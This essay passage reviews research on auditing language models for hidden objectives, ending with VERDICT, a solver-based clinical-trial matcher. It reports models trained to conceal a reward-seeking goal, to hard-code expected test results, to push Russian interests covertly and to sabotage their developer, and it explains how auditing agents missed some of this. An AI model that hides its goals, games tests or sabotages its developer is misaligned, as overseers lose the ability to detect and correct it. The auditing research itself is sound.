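Testing whether people can find a wrong objective requires a system whose objective is known to be wrong. Anthropic built one in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, exploiting any flaws in them, and to conceal that it was doing this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's internal weights and its training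 data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Unlike patient A, the members of the fourth team were experts, knew something might be wrong, and could ask as many questions as they liked. But one failure is weak evidence, because a different team might have succeeded with the same access.

Repeating the exercise with people is difficult, since nobody can play twice. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents in July 2025. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time. It tended to settle on its first idea and stick with it. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Two kinds of tool made the most difference: tools for examining the model's internal activity, and a search of its training data. The second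 resembles finding "predicted cost, next 12 months" in the hospital's files. In both cases, the investigator learns about the objective from what the developers used to create the system rather than from what the system writes about itself. (The researchers had also used this exercise while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high for other models.)

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden habits. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. All were also trained not to reveal the habit when asked. An AI agent that could only chat with the models included the right habit in its ten guesses 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a second model wrote many different document openings, and the model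 under investigation continued them as plain text.

Here, tools for looking inside the models helped less than clever prompting. How the researchers had planted the habit mattered more than most of the tools. The average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picked up a wrong objective by accident.

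The agents also failed to use a clue they had been given, as readers of refusal letters might. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A tool pointed the agents to the input and output formats of programming problems, but they went on asking general questions about puzzles. They needed to have already thought of the right hypothesis to use the clue.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report such habits. They planted known habits in several hundred copies of a model and trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own habit. The add-on also worked on models with habits it had not been trained on. An agent using it succeeded 59 percent of the time on the 56 models. The researchers then attached the add-on to a copy of the reward-seeking model from Anthropic's exercise. That copy had learned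 52 behaviours that reward models were supposed to score highly. In answer to 100 questions, it reported 2 of them without the add-on and 16 with it. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, the objective behind all 52.

A person might infer the objective from those 16 behaviours, as a case worker might suspect a cost objective after reading 16 letters about spending. The person would still have to confirm it.

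Objectives are easier to find when nobody has trained the model to hide them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One researcher, helped by an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, correctly sorted all five within two hours. In one conversation, the reasoning text plainly referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. So reasoning text can reveal an objective, at least if the model has learned to describe the objective but not to conceal it.

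The agent alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging versions. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its summaries and average scores obscured the evidence because the harmless versions also behaved oddly sometimes. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A patients' association with thousands of letters could miss a problem in the same way if it looks only at averages.

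### Deciding from a written policy

A developer can design a system so that the language model doesn't make the decision, instead of asking the model for its reasons. VERDICT, which Stanford researchers and others presented in September 2026, matches patients to clinical trials this way. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes the steps.

1. A language model translates the trial's entry requirements into logical conditions, such as a diagnosis or a range for a laboratory result.
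2. It searches the patient's record for evidence on each condition. Where there is none, it applies a written policy for missing information. Each condition ends up marked as observed, filled in by policy, or unresolved.
3. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision.
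5. The language model puts the result into words, including everything the system assumed.

VERDICT's reasons are faithful to the logical version of the case because the solver derived the decision from them. The researchers compared VERDICT with matchers in which a language model decides directly. They took refusals, edited the patient's record to remove the stated obstacles, and ran the matcher again. The best of these matchers changed its decision 65 percent of the time and the worst 26.6 percent. A clinician who checked a sample found about 80 percent of the edits valid, so some of the failures came from invalid edits. VERDICT's solver always changes its decision when the conditions given as reasons change, although the language model can still misread the record or the rules.

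VERDICT gave reliable reasons without losing accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, it did better than every other matcher tested, with each of three underlying models. Giving the other matchers the policy for missing information didn't make them follow it reliably. Even with the policy already applied to each condition, their decisions followed it only 71 to 81 percent of the time. In 16 blind comparisons with one of these matchers, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation 13 times and called the other three ties. However, only one clinician took part, and the patient records were artificial.

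The researchers traced the causes of 59 remaining errors, in which the answer from VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, differed from the official one. The language model had misread the text in only 10 of them. In 31, the record lacked some information, and the policy filled the gap differently from the people who had judged the case.

Patient A's problem comes from a gap in her record. Suppose her hospital adopts a system like VERDICT and writes a policy that admits anyone with three signs of serious illness from a list. The list includes poor kidney function and two hospital stays in the past year. Under the policy, the system assumes that a test result is normal if there is no test on record. Patient A has two of the signs and has never had her kidneys tested, because she can't afford it. Her letter would have to include a sentence such as "We found no kidney test and assumed that the result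 would be normal."

She can see from this sentence that the programme counts people as healthy when nobody has examined them, which is much the same mistake as treating low spending as a sign of health. She can object to this without anyone else's records, and she can ask for a test. A language model that decided directly might have made the same assumption without mentioning it.

Other faults in the policy would be harder to see. The letter might tell her that two hospital stays would have qualified her, but not that poor patients are less likely to go to hospital than others who are just as ill. If several equally small changes would reverse the decision, the solver may report only one of them, so there is still a choice of which true explanation to give. And if the policy admits anyone with a "risk score" of at least 55 from some older software, the solver will take the score as given.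 The old cost forecast would then still determine who gets a nurse, even though the solver's logic was valid.

| Fault | What the letter would show |
|---|---|
| The language model misread her record | The evidence it used for each condition, which she can check |
| The policy treats missing tests as normal results | The assumption, stated outright |
| A cut-off or an "and" that nobody intended | The condition, which someone who knows the programme could recognise as wrong |
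| A criterion that is a poor sign of illness | The criterion, but not how badly it fails or for whom |
| A score from another system with the wrong label | The score, but not what it predicts |
| A sign of illness that the policy leaves out | Nothing |
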